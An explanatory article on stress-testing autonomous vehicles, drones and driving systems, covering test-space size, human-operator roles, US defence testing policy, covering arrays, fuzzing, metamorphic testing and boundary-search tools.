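# Stress-testing autonomous systems and keeping a human operator alongside them

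## What is being tested, and why no test can cover everything

Stress-testing an autonomous system means deliberately looking for the conditions in which it fails. An autonomous system is a machine that senses, decides and acts towards a goal without continuous human control. Driverless taxis and survey drones that plan their own routes are examples. These machines meet more situations in service than anyone can test beforehand, so testers have to choose which ones are worth testing. Many armed forces and companies also keep a human operator alongside the machine, hoping that someone who knows it will sometimes fail can catch what the tests missed. Research on both practices comes mostly from military vehicles, aviation and automated driving.

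An uncrewed system is a vehicle with nobody on board. It isn't necessarily autonomous, because a pilot in a ground station may be flying it by hand the whole time. A driverless taxi carrying a passenger is autonomous but not uncrewed.

### Autonomy and artificial intelligence

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) is a manual of about 190 pages, written mainly for government teams that test a system independently of its maker. It gathers policy, known difficulties and recommended methods, and is not binding. It covers military machines that act physically on land, in water, in the air or in space. It does not cover simple automatic devices, business software or decision aids that only advise a person.

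The guidebook distinguishes autonomy from artificial intelligence (AI), terms that people often use interchangeably. Autonomy means that someone has delegated a task to a machine. AI is one way to carry out that task. The department counts complex hand-written rules as AI, as well as machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data.

What testers measure depends on this distinction. They can score an AI component, such as a program that labels sonar images, by its share of correct labels, with no particular use in mind, but they have to judge the whole vehicle by whether it accomplishes its mission in its real setting, with the people around it. If a program labels 98 of 100 stored images correctly but the two it mislabels both show mines half buried in mud, the vehicle may still miss such a mine on a mission.

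### Where a machine can go wrong

Engineers often describe the work of an autonomous machine as an observe-orient-decide-act cycle (the OODA loop), a model that the US Air Force officer John Boyd drew from air combat. The guidebook applies it to a sample autonomous undersea vehicle. Suppose a navy sends an underwater vehicle to survey a stretch of seabed for mines. The vehicle observes by sending out sonar pulses and reading its depth gauge and motion sensors. It orients by working out from those readings where it is, how much charge it has left, and whether the echo ahead is a rock or a mine. It decides whether to carry on, take a closer look or turn back, acts by driving its propeller and fins, and then starts the cycle again.

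Sensing can fail when a layer of warmer water bends the sound and no echo returns. If the echo is clear, the software may still mistake a lost lobster pot for a mine, or the vehicle may misjudge its own position, since satellite navigation does not work under water. Planning can fail when the vehicle has judged its surroundings and position correctly but detours around so many harmless objects that it has too little charge to get home. Even with a good plan, control can fail when a tidal current pushes the hull sideways faster than the fins can correct.

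All of these failures can look the same from the ship that launched the vehicle, because the crew sees only that it did not come back. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) centres on this problem. The paper was written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research body that advises the US government, and it describes the same cycle as perceiving, reasoning and selecting. A person looking at a scene simply sees what is there, but a machine has to decide whether a signal indicates an object at all, then what kind of object, then how many, and a designer or a training process has to supply each of those decisions. When the machine misbehaves, nobody knows in advance which decision went wrong or whether the sensor was just broken, so testers need instruments that record what happens inside the software. Sparrow and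 colleagues caution that in some kinds of AI the steps are not clearly separated.

Two Tesla cars in "auto-pilot" mode have run into stationary fire engines at 60 miles an hour, and an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road at night. We cannot tell from a crash alone whether the hardware failed, the software had a defect, or the car did exactly what its designers had chosen. Each cause needs a different repair, and in the last case there may be no repair that does not make the car worse at something else.

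### The size of the test space

A scenario is a test situation with a specific value for every condition that the testers vary. The test space is the set of all scenarios those conditions can form. If the testers of the underwater vehicle vary ten conditions (depth, current, seabed type, battery charge and six more) and each can take ten values, the test space holds 10 × 10 × … × 10 = 10¹⁰, or ten billion, scenarios. Running them all would take about 317 years at one second each, and more than a million years at sea, where a run might last an hour.

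Those figures assume that a scenario always ends the same way. Sensor noise and chance usually make the outcome vary, and running each scenario thirty times raises the total from 317 years to roughly 9,500.

Running simulators in parallel makes it feasible to test every combination of ten conditions, but not of twenty. Ten thousand simulators would get through the ten billion one-second scenarios in less than twelve days. Each added condition multiplies the total by ten, so with twenty conditions the same simulators would need about 317 million years. Even twenty is not many, because conditions can change during a scenario. If the current can take any of ten values in each of ten successive minutes, it alone has ten billion possible histories.

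The machine's own state adds to the number of cases to test. Sparrow and colleagues include its memory contents, current mission and available courses of action, and call the result a state-space explosion. Systems that keep learning after delivery are even harder to test, because even their possible states are hard to predict.

Sparrow and colleagues think testers cannot sample the space of possible conditions the way pollsters sample a population. A sample represents the whole only if the sampler knows how often each kind of case occurs, and for autonomous systems those frequencies are likely to be unknown, "even in the absence of an adversary". An enemy will look for the rare combinations. The usual statistical methods for spreading a few test points over many conditions do not guarantee coverage either, because these systems respond so unevenly. Two similar scenarios may lie on either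 side of a performance boundary, where a small change in conditions causes a large change in outcome, so a pass in one is little evidence that the system will pass in the other.

The argument about frequencies probably applies more strongly to war than to driving, because a taxi company can log how often its cars meet fog or cyclists in one city, but no one has logs of a war that has not started. The argument does not cover every device with some autonomy. Anti-lock brakes pump automatically, but they are triggered by comparing one well-understood sensor reading with a threshold, and Sparrow and colleagues see no new difficulty in testing them. Testing gets harder as a system combines more inputs.

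A gap in testing is also more serious for a machine than for a crew. People's training and common sense prevent many failures that no one has written down, and once a machine replaces the person, testers have to check for those failures explicitly. Machines that share a design and training are also likely to share faults, so a whole fleet could fail in the same way, possibly at the same moment.

Sparrow and colleagues still propose searching the test space efficiently for problems, but they acknowledge that this may not be enough and would use all the available evidence to argue that a system is dependable. Armed forces already rely on this kind of argument for explosives and other energetic materials. They field them on the basis of analyses that put the chance of catastrophe below one in a million or one in ten million, though nobody could run enough trials to confirm a figure that low.

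### Adding a person

A human partner may be able to deal with situations the testers never tried, but also makes the system harder to test. According to Sparrow and colleagues, the space of possible situations grows even faster when a machine shares perception, reasoning or choice of action with people, because timing and psychology then matter too. They estimate that real-time interaction adds "orders of magnitude" to the difficulty of assuring the whole system. Simple arithmetic also shows how fast the space grows. If the operator of the underwater vehicle varies in just three traits, say workload, alertness and trust in the machine, with ten levels each, the 317 years of testing become about 317,000. Ten thousand simulators would help little, because a live operator can only work in real time.

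Sharing decisions between people and machines also changes the order of work. In a traditional programme, engineers finish a prototype and then train people to use it. When decisions are shared, the plan for who does what, and when, becomes part of the design. In 2018 Sparrow and colleagues found no theory to guide that plan, and they recommended early experiments with real operators or close stand-ins. Seven years later, the Department of Defense still listed as a difficulty that its models and measures of human-autonomy teaming (people and an autonomous system sharing a task) "are not yet comprehensive or mature". A test team can therefore bring in a human to cover the machine's gaps without having an established way to measure how well the two perform together.

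The person's role in the cycle matters a great deal. A human *in the loop* approves each action. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023), a briefing for members of the US Congress, puts certain "fire and forget" guided missiles in this class because a person selects the target, even though the missile then guides itself. A human *on the loop* supervises and can intervene, as the safety driver in the Uber car was supposed to do, though she did not prevent the collision. A human *out of the loop* takes no part while the machine carries out its task. This is the case for the underwater vehicle whenever it is too deep for a radio link, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives lost or jammed communications as a main reason why armed forces might want lethal autonomous weapons. One machine can combine these positions. The underwater vehicle, for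 example, may navigate with nobody in the loop but still have to surface and ask for approval before it destroys a mine.

American doctrine appears to be shifting from the first position to the second. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV, describes revised targeting principles that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing them. The principles describe a future move away from systems in which a human initiates actions, towards ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and state that the speed of future war may require complete autonomy. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which is compatible with the principles if the official was describing only current practice.

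### Two kinds of testing

Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its technical requirements while engineers can still change the design. Operational testing comes later and checks whether the people who will use the system can do their mission with it under realistic conditions. The guidebook covers developmental testing. Under the Department of Defense's general instruction on testing, this work begins while officials are still drafting the requirements, so that every requirement is measurable. The department concedes that testers have often had little part in that stage for traditional systems. It considers involving them early far more important for autonomous systems, because designers have to build in the means of testing. For example, testers will have no record of what a vehicle took an echo to be unless the vehicle was designed to keep one.

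### Directive 3000.09

Weapons are also subject to binding rules. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, replaced a version from 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once a person activates it, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

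The directive requires realistic developmental and operational testing of both, including analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behavior nobody designed that appears only when the parts work together. Where a weapon contains AI, testers must confirm that the AI is as robust as its design requires and that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms on new data. When the software changes after the first operational tests, testers must show that critical safety features have not degraded and must look for new operating states, each of which may need its own tests. The directive covers only weapons, but the Department of Defense recommends the same principles for every autonomous system.

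Under the directive, designs will let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself, so the phrase does not promise a human in the loop, though readers often take it that way. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. Testers can use a trial to find out what a commander knew and how long she had to think, but the directive gives them no level at which the design passes or fails.

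Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". The review's practical effect is uncertain. In 2019, before the current version of the policy, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet had to undergo the review, so either no proposal had met the criteria for review or some had received waivers.

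The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. No new version was publicly known by early October, though one may exist, since the April targeting doctrine also went unannounced. The 2023 wording is therefore the latest that outsiders can check. Even its basic terms are in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, considers the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap.

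The memorandum also gives testers more to cover, because it requires AI for national security to be robust. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Operating conditions are the range of environments, tasks and system states that designers build a system for. They limit what has to be tested, but there is no such limit on the conditions outside them. The memorandum gave the department and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods for review.

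## Choosing which conditions, faults and inputs to vary

Testers can run only a tiny fraction of the possible tests, so what they find depends largely on what they choose to vary. They usually begin with a situation described in words and turn it into numbers so that a simulator or field crew can reproduce it.

### From a description to exact values

A small drone carries medicine from a hospital roof to a village clinic four kilometres away and flies home. It navigates by camera and satellite positioning, and an operator at the hospital follows it over a radio link. An engineer who knows the route might describe a hard afternoon as windy, with a low sun, a crane near the route, a patchy link and a part-used battery, but two test crews would set up different flights from that description. The engineer therefore gives each condition a range and picks one value from each.

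| Condition | In words | Range | One scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | windy | 5 to 15 metres per second | 11 metres per second |
| Light | low sun | 0° to 20° above the horizon | 6° |
| Obstacle | crane near the route | 5 to 50 metres from the planned path | 12 metres |
| Radio link | patchy | 5% to 40% of messages lost | 25% |
| Battery | part used | 50% to 90% charge at take-off | 60% |

Only the last column is a scenario in the strict sense. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) makes a similar separation for driving and calls the fixed part a template. The template specifies, for example, the type of road and whether each car is turning or going straight. Adding numbers such as the speeds and the starting gap turns it into a scenario. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety,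 tests cars this way. In one of its templates, a car comes up behind another that brakes, and the testers vary the speeds.

A template also determines which conditions the tests leave out. Parashar and Fan note that the braking template varies only the speeds of the two cars and omits road works, which make a failure much more likely. The drone table has no row for rain, so no flight drawn from it will show whether the drone can still detect the crane through a wet lens.

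### Sampling the ranges

Testing every combination of ten values for each of the five conditions would take 100,000 flights. The Department of Defense requires its testers to choose among these combinations using statistical methods such as design of experiments, which aims to learn as much as possible from each test.

A space-filling design, such as the common Latin hypercube, spreads a fixed number of scenarios as evenly as possible over all the ranges. To plan 100 flights with a Latin hypercube, the engineer divides each condition's range into 100 equal slices, then combines the slices of different conditions at random, using each slice exactly once. The wind then takes 100 different values between 5 and 15 metres per second. A full grid would test far fewer values of each condition. With five conditions, 100 flights allow only two values of each, because three would require 243 flights.

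If the drone fails whenever the wind is above 14 metres per second, ten of the 100 flights will fail. But suppose it fails only when each of the five conditions lies in one particular tenth of its range. That region is 0.1⁵, or one hundred-thousandth, of the space, so 100 flights have about one chance in a thousand of hitting it. An even spread covers each condition well by itself but can still miss a small region defined by a combination of conditions. One response is adaptive sampling, which uses early results to choose where to place later tests.

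Suppose the engineer now lists ten conditions and treats each as either on or off. Testing every combination would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 flights. A covering array is a shorter list of tests that includes every combination of settings for any two conditions. Arrays of higher strength do the same for any three conditions, or more. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) lists the smallest arrays known. For ten on/off conditions, the smallest array that covers every pair has six tests, and the smallest that covers every triple has twelve.

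A construction that they describe gives these six flights for the drone:

| Condition | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Test 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong wind | – | on | on | on | – | – |
| Low sun | – | on | on | – | on | – |
| Rain | – | on | on | – | – | on |
| Crane near route | – | on | – | on | on | – |
| Birds | – | on | – | on | – | on |
| Weak radio link | – | on | – | – | on | on |
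| Heavy load | – | – | on | on | on | – |
| No satellite signal | – | – | on | on | – | on |
| Low battery | – | – | on | – | on | on |
| Blocked landing pad | – | – | – | on | on | on |

Every condition is off in test 1. Each is on in three of tests 2 to 6, and no two conditions have the same three. Any two groups of three tests out of five overlap, so any two conditions are on together at least once. Because the groups differ, each condition is also on at least once while the other is off. There are ten ways to choose three tests out of five, so six tests are enough for ten conditions, but an eleventh would require a seventh test.

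In these six flights, any two of strong wind, a weak link and a low battery occur together at least once, but all three never do. The flights will therefore miss a fault that makes the drone crash only when it has to fly home against strong wind on a low battery while the weak link prevents the operator from sending it a nearer landing site. The twelve-test array would include that combination, but it could miss a particular combination of four conditions. Covering every combination of four takes 24 tests. For combinations of five, Lawrence and colleagues could only establish that the minimum is between 48 and 56.

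What the array can find also depends on the value chosen for "on". If the crew tests strong wind at 12 metres per second and the trouble begins at 14, covering every combination of on and off will not reveal it. Finer steps require more tests, though still far fewer than exhaustive testing. With ten values for each of ten conditions, any pair has 100 combinations, so a pairwise array needs at least 100 tests, compared with ten billion to cover every combination of all ten conditions. NIST publishes upper limits for the sizes of many such arrays.

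Testers accept these gaps partly because of evidence, cited by Lawrence and colleagues, that most software errors come from interactions among a few input values. That evidence comes from conventional programs such as web browsers and servers. For a drone that steers by camera, it is a weaker guide to the vision software than to the battery management, because the vision software takes in a very large number of pixel values at once, and testers can't list those as ten conditions.

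In automatic domain randomization, software draws values at random from ranges that the testers set, both for the surroundings (lighting, weather, terrain) and for the machine itself (sensor noise, motor limits). The Department of Defense describes the method as a way to train machine-learning models and says testers can use it too. The draws will include combinations that nobody would have thought to specify, and a thousand simulated flights take hardly more human effort than ten.

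However, random drawing does not guarantee any particular combination. If a failure turns up once in a thousand draws on average, a run of 1,000 draws has a 37% chance of missing it (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 draws. The department also warns that the process can introduce bias, and that setting realistic ranges takes expertise in the field. Drawing each condition separately, for instance, makes thick fog as likely in a gale as in still air. If 20 of 1,000 random flights end in a crash, the drone will not necessarily crash on 2% of its deliveries, because real conditions are not spread evenly over the engineer's ranges.

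### Building scenarios from crash records

Testers can take conditions from records of past incidents instead of inventing them. Parashar and Fan did this with crash reports that the US road-safety regulator collects from companies operating automated cars. Each report has fixed categories, such as the type of road and what each vehicle was doing, and usually a short written account.

The researchers began with 2,295 crashes and excluded 384 with redacted accounts. They then kept only those in which both vehicles were going straight, turning left or turning right, because their simulator reproduces these movements easily. That left 235 crashes, about a tenth of the original set. The categories they used allow 25 templates, of which 14 occurred in the data. One template, with both vehicles going straight at an intersection and no road works, accounted for 104 of the 235 crashes. Only nine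 crashes involved road works.

Parashar and Fan had software sort the 235 crashes into 20 groups, by template and by the wording of the accounts, and made one scenario for each group, because drawing at random from such a lopsided set would mostly repeat the common kind. For each scenario, a language model, GPT-5.2, rewrote the account without incidental details such as the place and time, and changed whatever the simulator could not reproduce. It then turned the new account into exact settings for speeds, gaps and the shape of the road. After a trial run, it adjusted the settings to make the vehicles pass closer to each other.

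Of the 20 scenarios, 17 matched their template. In two, the other car moved in the wrong direction, and in one, the model added road works that did not belong. The system under test was a simple rule-based driver that follows the road and keeps its distance from the car in front. Before any adjustment, it collided in four scenarios, all with road works, including the one where the model had added them by mistake. In the other 16, adjustment narrowed the closest gap in 14, left it unchanged in one and more than doubled it in one. The driver was good at avoiding cars ahead of it, although it braked early and unsteadily. It often hit traffic cones and had side collisions when vehicles crossed paths.

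The weakness around road works is a useful discovery because road works appear in fewer than 4% of the crashes used. A set of 20 scenarios that copied the frequencies in the records would have included, on average, fewer than one with road works. But the scenarios follow real crashes less closely than "real-world" suggests. For one group, the records had no useful description of the crash, so the language model invented one. For two others, the model's rewritten account has a car going straight where the template has it turning left. Parashar and Fan also report no comparison with 20 scenarios chosen at random or by an experienced tester, so their results do not show how much the crash records contributed.

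Records also cover only what has happened to machines already in service, on the roads where companies chose to run them, and better software cannot change that. The hospital with the new drone may have a few incident reports from similar aircraft but will have none from its own valley.

### Breaking the machine's inputs and computer

All the drone flights so far took place in difficult conditions but with working equipment. Testers also need to know what happens when a sensor sends nonsense, the radio link drops or the onboard computer runs out of memory. The Department of Defense treats this as failure path testing, which follows the sequence of events from a fault to its result. Its list of faults to try includes invalid inputs, slow or broken networks, exhausted memory or processing power, and two processes interfering with each other by using the same data at once.

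A tester can deliberately cause a fault and check how the drone recovers. She might cut its link for 30 seconds when it is two kilometres out. The drone should then respond as its designers planned, perhaps by climbing to regain the signal and then turning back. She might also fill its memory with log files until the program that maps obstacles has no room left. It would be acceptable for the drone to slow down, report the problem and land, but much worse for it to fly on with a frozen map, avoiding a crane where it stood a minute ago.

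The department acknowledges that it is hard to map every path to failure in a complex system, and that some faults do no visible harm until after the test has ended. For example, a program that fails to release a little memory on every flight may pass a ten-minute test but freeze after a week of deliveries.

Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC) built an early tool for this kind of work, Automated Stress Testing for Autonomy Architectures (ASTAA), with US military funding in the early 2010s. According to NREC's *Stress Testing for Autonomous Systems*, the tool works through a system's external interfaces, where sensor readings and commands go in and out. Testers therefore do not need the source code, which a manufacturer may refuse to hand over. They can test a whole vehicle, or a single component long before there is a vehicle to drive.

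ASTAA then feeds in potentially abnormal data, such as sensor readings outside the possible range or values that make the software divide by zero. It continues until the system behaves unsafely, then produces a report of the problems. Engineers trace each problem to its cause and fix it. They can then send the same inputs to the new version, which is called regression testing. The CMU Robotics Institute's *Stress Testing Autonomous Systems* describes this kind of comparison as virtually impossible with traditional methods. In a field test, for example, engineers cannot reproduce the same gust of wind.

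A single bad number could disable the drone's battery check. Suppose its software turns the drone back when the time needed to fly home, calculated as distance divided by speed, exceeds the time left on the battery. If a faulty speed sensor sends the special value that computers use for "not a number", the calculated time is also "not a number". In standard computer arithmetic, any greater-than comparison with that value is false, so the check never triggers a return and no error message appears. Testers could expose this fault in seconds by sending the value deliberately, but flying more deliveries in bad weather would be unlikely to reveal it.

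NREC says that ASTAA can uncover errors that traditional tests are unlikely to find. The two Carnegie Mellon accounts explain the method but don't show how well it worked, since neither lists a specific fault that ASTAA found or a vehicle that it tested.

### Fuzz testing with valid traffic

Fuzz testing automatically sends a program large numbers of unusual inputs, and ASTAA's abnormal data is a form of it. When the input is a whole traffic scene, most random inputs make no sense. For example, a simulator will reject a car parked inside a building before the driving software receives the scene. Newer fuzzers therefore build scenes that are valid but awkward. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on testing automated driving, describes two of these fuzzers.

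AutoFuzz, from 2023, uses the simulator's rules about what a scene may contain as a grammar, so that it generates only valid scenes. It changes and recombines these scenes over many rounds. A neural network that learns from the results picks the scenes most likely to produce a new kind of traffic violation.

MARL-OT, from 2025, intervenes while the simulation is running. It first trains the surrounding cars together, by trial and error, to move into risky positions around the car under test. Once a risky pattern appears, rules take over and make one of those cars brake hard or change lanes. In the drone's case, several other aircraft would close in on its path before one suddenly stopped in front of it.

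Both tools concentrate testing where earlier results look dangerous, as does adaptive stress testing, an automated search for the most probable sequence of disturbances that makes a system fail. But a fuzzer that controls all the traffic can force a collision that no driver could have avoided. If the drone flies at 12 metres per second and can slow down by 4 metres per second every second, it needs 12² ÷ (2 × 4) = 18 metres to stop. If the test puts an obstacle 15 metres ahead and leaves no room to swerve, the drone can't avoid a collision, so the result doesn't show how well it avoids obstacles.

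CCTest, one of the methods in the review, uses this kind of calculation to find the hardest situations that a car could still handle safely, given its braking distance and acceleration. It then tests the driving software in those situations. A crash is treated as a failure of the software, because the car could have avoided it.

### Deciding whether the behaviour was wrong

Most outcomes are harder to judge than a crash. If the drone slows to half its speed and passes the crane at a distance of nine metres, that might be sensible caution or a sign that it misjudged the distance. Software testers call whatever decides such cases an oracle, and the lack of a reliable one is the oracle problem. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, consider it the main obstacle in testing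 autonomous systems. Several paths through a crowded space may all be acceptable, and human experts sometimes disagree about the right manoeuvre in a new situation. If a computer runs 10,000 scenarios overnight without a rule for passing and failing, engineers have to judge every recording by eye.

Metamorphic testing lets a tester find errors without knowing the right answer. Yousefizadeh and colleagues explain it with a program that calculates the sine of a number. The tester may not know the sine of x, but she knows that adding 2π to x leaves its sine unchanged. She runs the program on x and on x + 2π, and if the two results differ, at least one is wrong.

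A metamorphic relation has an input part, which states how two scenarios x₁ and x₂ differ, and an output part, which states how the system's results f(x₁) and f(x₂) must then compare. For the drone, the input part could be that the second flight is identical to the first except for thicker fog, and the output part could be that the drone passes the crane no faster than before. Suppose it passes at 6 metres per second in clear air and at 9 in fog. Neither speed is obviously wrong by itself, but the pair breaks the relation, so a computer can flag it as suspicious without asking a person.

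Consistency is a weaker standard than correctness. A program that returns zero for every number passes the sine test, and a drone that flies into the crane at the same speed in both flights satisfies the fog relation. The relation can also be wrong, because in fog the drone might choose a wider route around the crane, where a higher speed is safe. Testers also have to allow for small chance differences between runs, and the more they allow, the more real faults they miss. Metamorphic testing therefore works best alongside direct checks for things that are always wrong, such as hitting a crane.

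Yousefizadeh and colleagues use these relations to check software updates, which can break behaviour that worked before in scenarios nobody thinks to retest. Their tool, CoCoMagic, runs the old and new versions of a driving system on the same pairs of scenarios and searches for pairs in which one version violates a relation much more severely than the other. It evolves two collections together, one of starting scenarios and one of changes to them, such as different weather or an added pedestrian, and keeps the combinations that produce the largest differences between the versions. In tests on the driving system InterFuser in the Carla simulator, it found more distinct and severe differences than simpler search methods did. It also summarises the conditions behind the differences as if-then rules, so engineers get patterns to investigate as well as a list of scenes.

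The search starts from scenarios based on recorded driving and penalises those that stray far from them, because a failure near everyday conditions is more likely to happen after release. This is reasonable for a car that gets frequent updates and drives the same streets, but less so for a military vehicle facing an enemy. Users can adjust the strength of this penalty.

### What one carmaker uses

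There is plenty of research on generating scenarios, but it is harder to find out how companies use it. Song and colleagues consulted 21 practitioners at an unnamed, long-established carmaker; two of the paper's four authors work at Volvo Cars. The practitioners proposed 12 questions about testing automated driving, and five of the group then rated each question from one to five for importance and urgency. How to handle an infinite number of scenarios scored 3.2, and whether simulation can be trusted scored 4.2. The top two questions, tied at 4.4, were how end-to-end systems change testing and how to argue that their testing is complete. In these systems, one learned model replaces the separate programs for seeing, planning and steering.

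Song and colleagues found 16 papers on methods for testing such systems, all about generating critical scenarios, and presented them at a workshop. The company already used techniques similar to one of the methods, which works towards rare failures in stages to estimate how often they occur. The practitioners also valued CCTest, because differences in performance show up most clearly near the limit of what a car can manage, and they thought CoCoMagic could support their regression testing. They found MARL-OT highly relevant because they were moving from fixed scenarios to ones in which the traffic reacts.

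The practitioners found AutoFuzz promising but could not use it yet. Many of the company's scenarios are recordings of real drives, which its tools cannot freely change, and a fuzzer needs to be able to change everything. They considered another method too complex because it uses a long chain of AI models to produce video of dangerous traffic from several camera angles. They expected that fitting it into their existing tools would take a lot of engineering. They gave low priority to a method that searches for traffic deadlocks because collisions matter more to them.

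They most often doubted whether the tests were realistic. They questioned a method that alters individual pixels in a video to mislead the car's steering and acceleration, because a real camera might never record such an image. But they found another deliberate attack highly relevant, in which researchers optimise a patch printed on a pedestrian's T-shirt until the driving system behaves unsafely. The company had seen a similar problem occur without an attack, when a pedestrian's clothes blended into the background and the car partly or entirely missed the person.

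These judgements come from practitioners at one company who saw the methods presented at a workshop but did not try them, so they are better evidence of what hinders adoption than of which method finds the most faults. Song and colleagues screened 159 papers on completeness and kept one. Its method takes real drives that show a particular skill, such as changing lanes, and learns how conditions like speed and distance occur together in them. It can then generate plausible variations and avoid some of the odd combinations that come from drawing each condition separately. The practitioners were already taking a similar approach, but had no agreed way to set a coverage target or to say what reaching it would prove about safety.

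## Finding where performance breaks down

Testers learn little from a test when they can already predict the result. Suppose the underwater vehicle from the mine survey has to pass a single rock in calm water with a full battery, and its engineers are 99% sure it will succeed. In information theory, which measures how much uncertainty a result removes, that run provides 0.08 bits of information on average. A run with a 50% chance of success provides one bit, about twelve times as much.

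Easy tests can also make a system look better than it is. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes a car joining a main road while another car approaches the same point, both at the same constant speed. If each car blocks the road from five metres before the meeting point to five metres after it, they can collide only when their starting distances from that point differ by ten metres or less. In every other case, the joining car would pass the test even if it ignored the other car.

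Scenarios are more informative near a performance boundary, where a small change in conditions causes a large change in outcome. *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) gives an example from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. A simulated underwater vehicle has to reach a waypoint on limited fuel, with several obstacles in the way. When one obstacle is at position 0.80 on the map's horizontal axis, the vehicle collides. Moving the obstacle to 0.79 closes a narrow channel. The vehicle now avoids the obstacles, estimates that the way round is too long for its remaining fuel, and heads for its recovery point instead.

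The vehicle misses its waypoint in both runs, so a tester who scored only mission success would record two identical failures. Scoring safety as well would show her that a shift of 0.01 determines whether the vehicle is wrecked or returns home. Because nothing else changed, she can compare the two logs and look for the point where the software's decisions diverged.

### The Range Adversarial Planning Tool

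The laboratory built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) to find such pairs in simulation, so that test ranges could use their expensive field trials on those pairs. It works with any simulation that has adjustable settings. According to Mullins and colleagues, earlier automated searches looked only for collisions, whereas RAPT looks for any change in the tester's scores.

The tester first defines the test space, which might include obstacle positions, ocean currents and mission details. She then defines a score tree, which turns measurements into verdicts. The bottom level of the tree contains continuous measures, such as the vehicle's closest distance to each obstacle. A threshold converts each measure into a pass or fail, and higher levels combine the results. Mission success requires the underwater vehicle to reach every waypoint and complete every task. Safety success requires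 it to avoid all obstacles and no-go areas and reach the recovery point. If it finishes its survey but comes within three metres of a rock when the minimum is five, it succeeds on the mission but fails on safety.

The choice of scores determines which boundaries the tool can find. More scores can reveal more kinds of boundary, but they spread the search more thinly. Mullins and colleagues therefore recommend searching on a few scores, then using the detailed measurements to find causes.

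RAPT then runs some simulations and uses the results to train a surrogate model, a fast approximation that predicts the scores of scenarios that haven't been run. The best-performing version of the search, nearest-neighbor density and variance (NNDV), picks new scenarios that are far from earlier samples and for which the surrogate predicts high variance. The new results improve the surrogate, and the cycle repeats.

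A simple example with one condition shows why the search needs both criteria. Suppose the vehicle safely passes an obstacle at 0.2 and 0.4 but hits it at 0.6 and 0.8. The results on either side of 0.5 differ, so the search tests 0.5 next. If each new run halves the gap that contains the boundary, ten runs narrow it from 0.2 to about 0.0002, while ten evenly spaced runs would narrow it only to about 0.02. But a search based only on differing results would keep halving the same gap and might never find that the vehicle is safe again at 0.95. Because the search also favors scenarios far from those already tested, it eventually runs one there.

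When the simulations are finished, clustering software groups the scenarios by their scores. For any two groups, it then pairs the scenarios that are each other's nearest neighbour in the opposite group. The scenarios in each pair are close together but have different outcomes, like the obstacle at 0.80 and at 0.79. An earlier paper on the method, *Adaptive generation of challenging scenarios for testing and evaluation of autonomous vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2018), also ranked scenarios by how well they reveal changes in the system's behaviour.

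### When the same scenario can end differently

The 2018 method relied on a scenario always ending the same way, but many don't, especially the difficult ones. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025), a study of obstacle avoidance in simulated drones, found that the same corner case often passes in some runs and fails in others.

The 2019 study added this kind of chance to the underwater simulation. The vehicle's sonar had a range of 100 metres and could detect obstacles that were not on its map. Its inertial navigation system estimated position from the vehicle's own motion, and the estimate slowly drifted. The no-go areas were on the map but invisible to sonar, so the vehicle could avoid them only if it knew where it was. It had to explore two survey areas and return to a recovery point. Mullins and colleagues varied five parameters: the start time, and the latitude and longitude of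 one obstacle and one no-go area. They generated 40,000 scenarios and ran each ten times.

In one of three runs of the same scenario, the vehicle succeeded completely. In another it returned safely without completing the mission, and in the third it completed the mission but broke a safety rule. The vehicle took nearly the same path each time. Small errors in its estimated position were enough to take it through the no-go area or past the edge of a survey area that the researchers had deliberately made small. The planning software did not allow for those errors.

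To measure how noise affects the search, the researchers compared the adaptive search, NNDV, with a Sobol design, a common space-filling method. They used artificial functions with one or two inputs and known boundaries, modelled on the outputs of the vehicle simulation. They measured how many samples fell within 0.01 units of the true boundary and how much of the boundary the samples covered. NNDV found the right regions and located the boundaries more tightly than the Sobol design, but it got worse as noise widened the boundary. Once the standard deviation of the boundary's width reached 0.35, NNDV was spreading its samples evenly, as the Sobol design does. The comparison does not show how large NNDV's advantage would be in the five-parameter vehicle simulation.

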